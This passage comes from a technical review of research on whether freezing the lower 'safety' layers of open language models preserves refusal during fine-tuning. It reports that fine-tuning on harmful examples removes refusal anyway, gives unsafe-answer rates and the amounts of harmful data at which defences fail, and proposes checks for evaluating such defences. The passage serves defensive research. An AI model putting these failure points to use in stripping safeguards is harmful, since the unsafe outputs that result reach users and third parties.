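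The ratings from the judge model, Llama-Guard-3, did show a difference. The table gives the share of answers it rated unsafe over three runs. This share was at most 0.09 for the aligned checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, as many upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96–0.97 |
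| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.89–0.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 0.84–0.88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.92–0.97 |

Freezing the lower layers made the answers less harmful in every checkpoint, though only slightly in Llama. Many of the safer answers, like the earlier one about stealing company data, contained no recognised refusal phrase, but two thirds of these included an explicit legal or ethical warning. Freezing therefore preserved some safe behaviour, but most of these models still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests.

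The result doesn't depend on LoRA. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama with full fine-tuning, the refusal rate again fell to 0.01 or less, and the unsafe share fell from 0.96–0.98 to 0.67–0.85. Freezing far more of the network, all but the last one or two layers, helped only the two OLMo checkpoints, which kept refusal rates of 0.33 to 0.96. In the other four models, the rate still fell to 0.13 or below.

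### Why restored refusal doesn't predict protection

Patching and freezing involve different models. A lockstep patch tests a hybrid that combines the aligned lower layers with upper layers, U, taken from a training run in which the lower layers could also change. If engineers freeze the aligned lower layers and train again, they get different upper layers, U′. A successful patch shows that the model refuses with U, but this is only weak evidence that it would refuse with U′.

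In an invented example, a model's refusal margin is 8 logits. Harmful training with no layers frozen lowers it by 7 through changes in the lower layers and by 3 through changes in the upper ones. The margin is now −2, and the model complies with harmful requests. Restoring the lower layers raises the margin to 5, and the model refuses. But if the lower layers are frozen from the start, the training loss still rewards harmful answers, so the upper layers change until they alone have lowered the margin by 10. The model then complies, even though patching correctly measured the lower layers' effect in the first run.

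The weight changes in Llama fit this account. As Lee and colleagues froze more layers, the average change to each trainable matrix grew to 1.57 times its size in the unrestricted run. Ordinary training produced these larger changes without anyone designing a way around the freeze.

Patching the newly damaged Llama checkpoints shows where refusal now returned:

| Frozen layers in Llama | Recovery depth in three runs |
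|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29 or above |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

Some of this shift in recovery depth is inevitable, because patching unchanged layers has no effect and refusal can return only above the frozen layers. The size of the shift is more informative. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusal could have returned at layer 18 or 19, but patching had almost no effect until layer 27. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 didn't change the recovery depth, so the damage moves only when the freeze covers the layers where it would otherwise occur.

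In the other five checkpoints, the recovery depth ended up two to nine layers above the boundary. Two of these, OLMo-2-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, are weaker tests of the idea. Some of their unrestricted runs had a recovery depth slightly above the boundary Lee and colleagues chose, so the freeze may have left part of the original region unfrozen.

### The published safety layers

To test freezing their "safety layers", Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on thousands of ordinary instructions with no harmful content. They then measured the share of 520 harmful requests that each model did not refuse. Lee and colleagues later froze the same bands while training on 100 harmful examples. As a control, they froze an equally wide band of higher layers. The table gives both results.

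| Model | Frozen band | Willing to answer after ordinary data: nothing frozen | Band frozen | Refusal after harmful data: nothing frozen | Band frozen | Control band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 | 44.4% | 9.6% | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 | 10.6% | 2.9% | 0.01–0.13 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 | 18.3% | 5.6% | 0.01–0.09 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.04–0.15 |
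| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 40.0% | 7.1% | 0.01 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.00–0.03 |

The published bands did no better than the control bands against harmful data, except possibly in Gemma, where the control band still did better than the published band in one of three runs.

With ordinary data, the freeze prevented most of the safety loss without lowering the models' scores on the fine-tuned task. The position of the frozen layers also seems to have mattered, since Li and colleagues report that freezing other blocks of neighbouring layers did not preserve safety. Freezing the scattered safety-critical weights that Wei, Huang and colleagues located did not preserve it either, and Llama-3 answered 43.7% of harmful requests after that freeze.

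The two results are compatible. Training on harmful examples directly rewards compliance, so if one route is blocked, training still favors changes that produce compliance by another. Ordinary examples provide no such reward, so any loss of refusal is a side effect, and blocking the layers where it arises may be enough to prevent it. This explanation is an inference, because Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with harmless data.

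Li and colleagues' evaluation included harmful examples mixed into 1,000 ordinary ones, although Lee and colleagues describe it as using only ordinary and backdoor data. With 50 harmful examples, freezing the band reduced the share of requests Llama-2 answered from 26.0% to 7.9%. With 200, the share was 68.3% even with the band frozen. Phi-3-mini's share rose from 8.1% to 78.8% over the same range. The original experiments already showed that the protection weakened as harmful data increased.

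### Where freezing helps

Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when they reduced the number of harmful examples. The next table gives refusal rates for the checkpoints where a few harmful examples were enough to remove refusal.

| Checkpoint | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Frozen up to the recovery depth | As many upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
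| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

Freezing the lower layers kept refusal near its original level in Llama and OLMo-2-7B, while freezing the upper layers did much less. In Yi, freezing the lower or upper layers worked about equally well. Llama's protection held with ten fine-tuning examples but had collapsed by 25.

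A company is more likely to have a few harmful examples hidden in useful data, so Lee and colleagues trained Llama on sets of 100 examples in which most examples taught a harmless task. When 5% were harmful, freezing layers 0 to 17 kept refusal at 0.74–0.92, compared with 0.00–0.10 without the freeze. It also reduced the unsafe share from 0.78–0.94 to 0.08–0.16. When 15% were harmful, refusal fell to 0.08–0.14 despite the freeze, and at 35% it was at most 0.04.

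The frozen model still learned the task. Its average loss on unseen reference answers fell from 1.94 to about 1.54, nearly nine tenths of the improvement when every layer could adapt, which brought the loss to about 1.49. As with the repairs that deleted parts of the update, this measure may overstate how well the model learned the task.

The protection at small doses may be partly because the upper layers get too little training to take over. At the default settings, five examples give about six weight updates and 100 give 75. But the mixed sets also gave 75 updates, so the number of harmful examples must matter too.

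These results support freezing lower layers when harmful data might slip in by accident, but they don't show that patching is needed to choose the boundary. Lee and colleagues compared the lower layers with the upper ones, but at these small doses they didn't compare the measured recovery depth with a simple default, such as the lower half of the network. In Llama, the two differ by only two layers.

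### The same problem in editing facts

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found this gap between locating and changing a behaviour in work on factual knowledge. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could state correctly, and located each one by causal tracing, which is activation patching with noise added to the subject's name. They also used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix, to insert a false answer at different layers.

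Edits were generally no more successful where tracing had found a larger effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

That comparison is less decisive because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, as well as erasing and strengthening facts, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and that an edit in one layer can override information from others.

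*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a similar result for single attention heads. The paper tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, searching for the change to each that made a model most truthful. For 5 of them, this worked as well as changing a larger set of heads chosen by probes, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. A successful intervention on one head is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour depends on that head alone.

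The components that matter for a task can also change during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied safety neurons) used patching to find 800 components important for arithmetic in Mistral-7B. Training only these components worked no better than training 800 random ones. Selecting the components from an already fine-tuned model gave better results. Attention components changed roles much more than MLPs did. The located components had a small advantage over random ones for removing biological knowledge, which depends more on MLPs. The difference between attention and MLPs can't fully explain the failed freezes, since freezing also failed when Lee and colleagues trained the MLPs.

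Knowing the location can help when it is established independently. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) stored invented personal data in chosen weights by updating only those weights during training on the data. A simple unlearning method that was given the location erased email addresses well and resisted later attempts to recover them. The best ordinary method also suppressed the answers, but the location of its changes was almost unrelated to the true location, and more of the addresses were recovered. For some other kinds of data, the two methods were equally resistant to recovery. Refusal differs because alignment training doesn't confine it to known weights, so later training can remove it by changing other weights.

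What a layer does may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesises that it is safer to edit the layers where a model looks up a fact than those where it extracts the answer, because knowledge left in the hidden states could reach the output by another path. For refusal, that would favour protecting the layers that recognise harm. But attempts to freeze lower layers failed, which suggests that this isn't enough when training rewards compliance.

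### Five checks and what they cost

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for anyone who wants to turn a location into a defence:

1. Test the defence against someone who knows how it works. For a freeze, this means training the layers that remain open.
2. Report the range in which it works, including the amount of harmful data at which it fails.
3. Measure over-refusal on harmless requests as well.
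4. Compare it with an equally large intervention that doesn't use the location, such as freezing as many layers elsewhere.
5. Give the people who rely on it a measurable sign of failure. The spectral detector described earlier would not pass this check.

These checks can take much more compute than the patching that suggested the location. Suppose engineers test a freeze on the example model with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 harmful examples. At each size they train three times with no freeze, three times with the proposed freeze and three times with an equally large control, which makes 45 fine-tunes. Under the earlier assumptions about length and number of passes, training takes about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and answering 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with every checkpoint takes another 3.5 × 10¹⁶. Together they use about ten times as much compute as a full layer sweep. One A100 could still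 finish within hours, but people need longer than that to design a serious test against an informed opponent.

A team that worries only about its own harmless data can run a smaller test by repeating its fine-tune twice, once with the layers up to the recovery depth frozen and once with the lower half frozen by default, and comparing refusal, over-refusal and task performance. For the 100-example fine-tune used earlier, both runs and their behavioural tests together take about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, slightly less than the full layer sweep. If freezing the lower half protects the model equally well, the team can skip the sweep the next time it fine-tunes that model on similar data.
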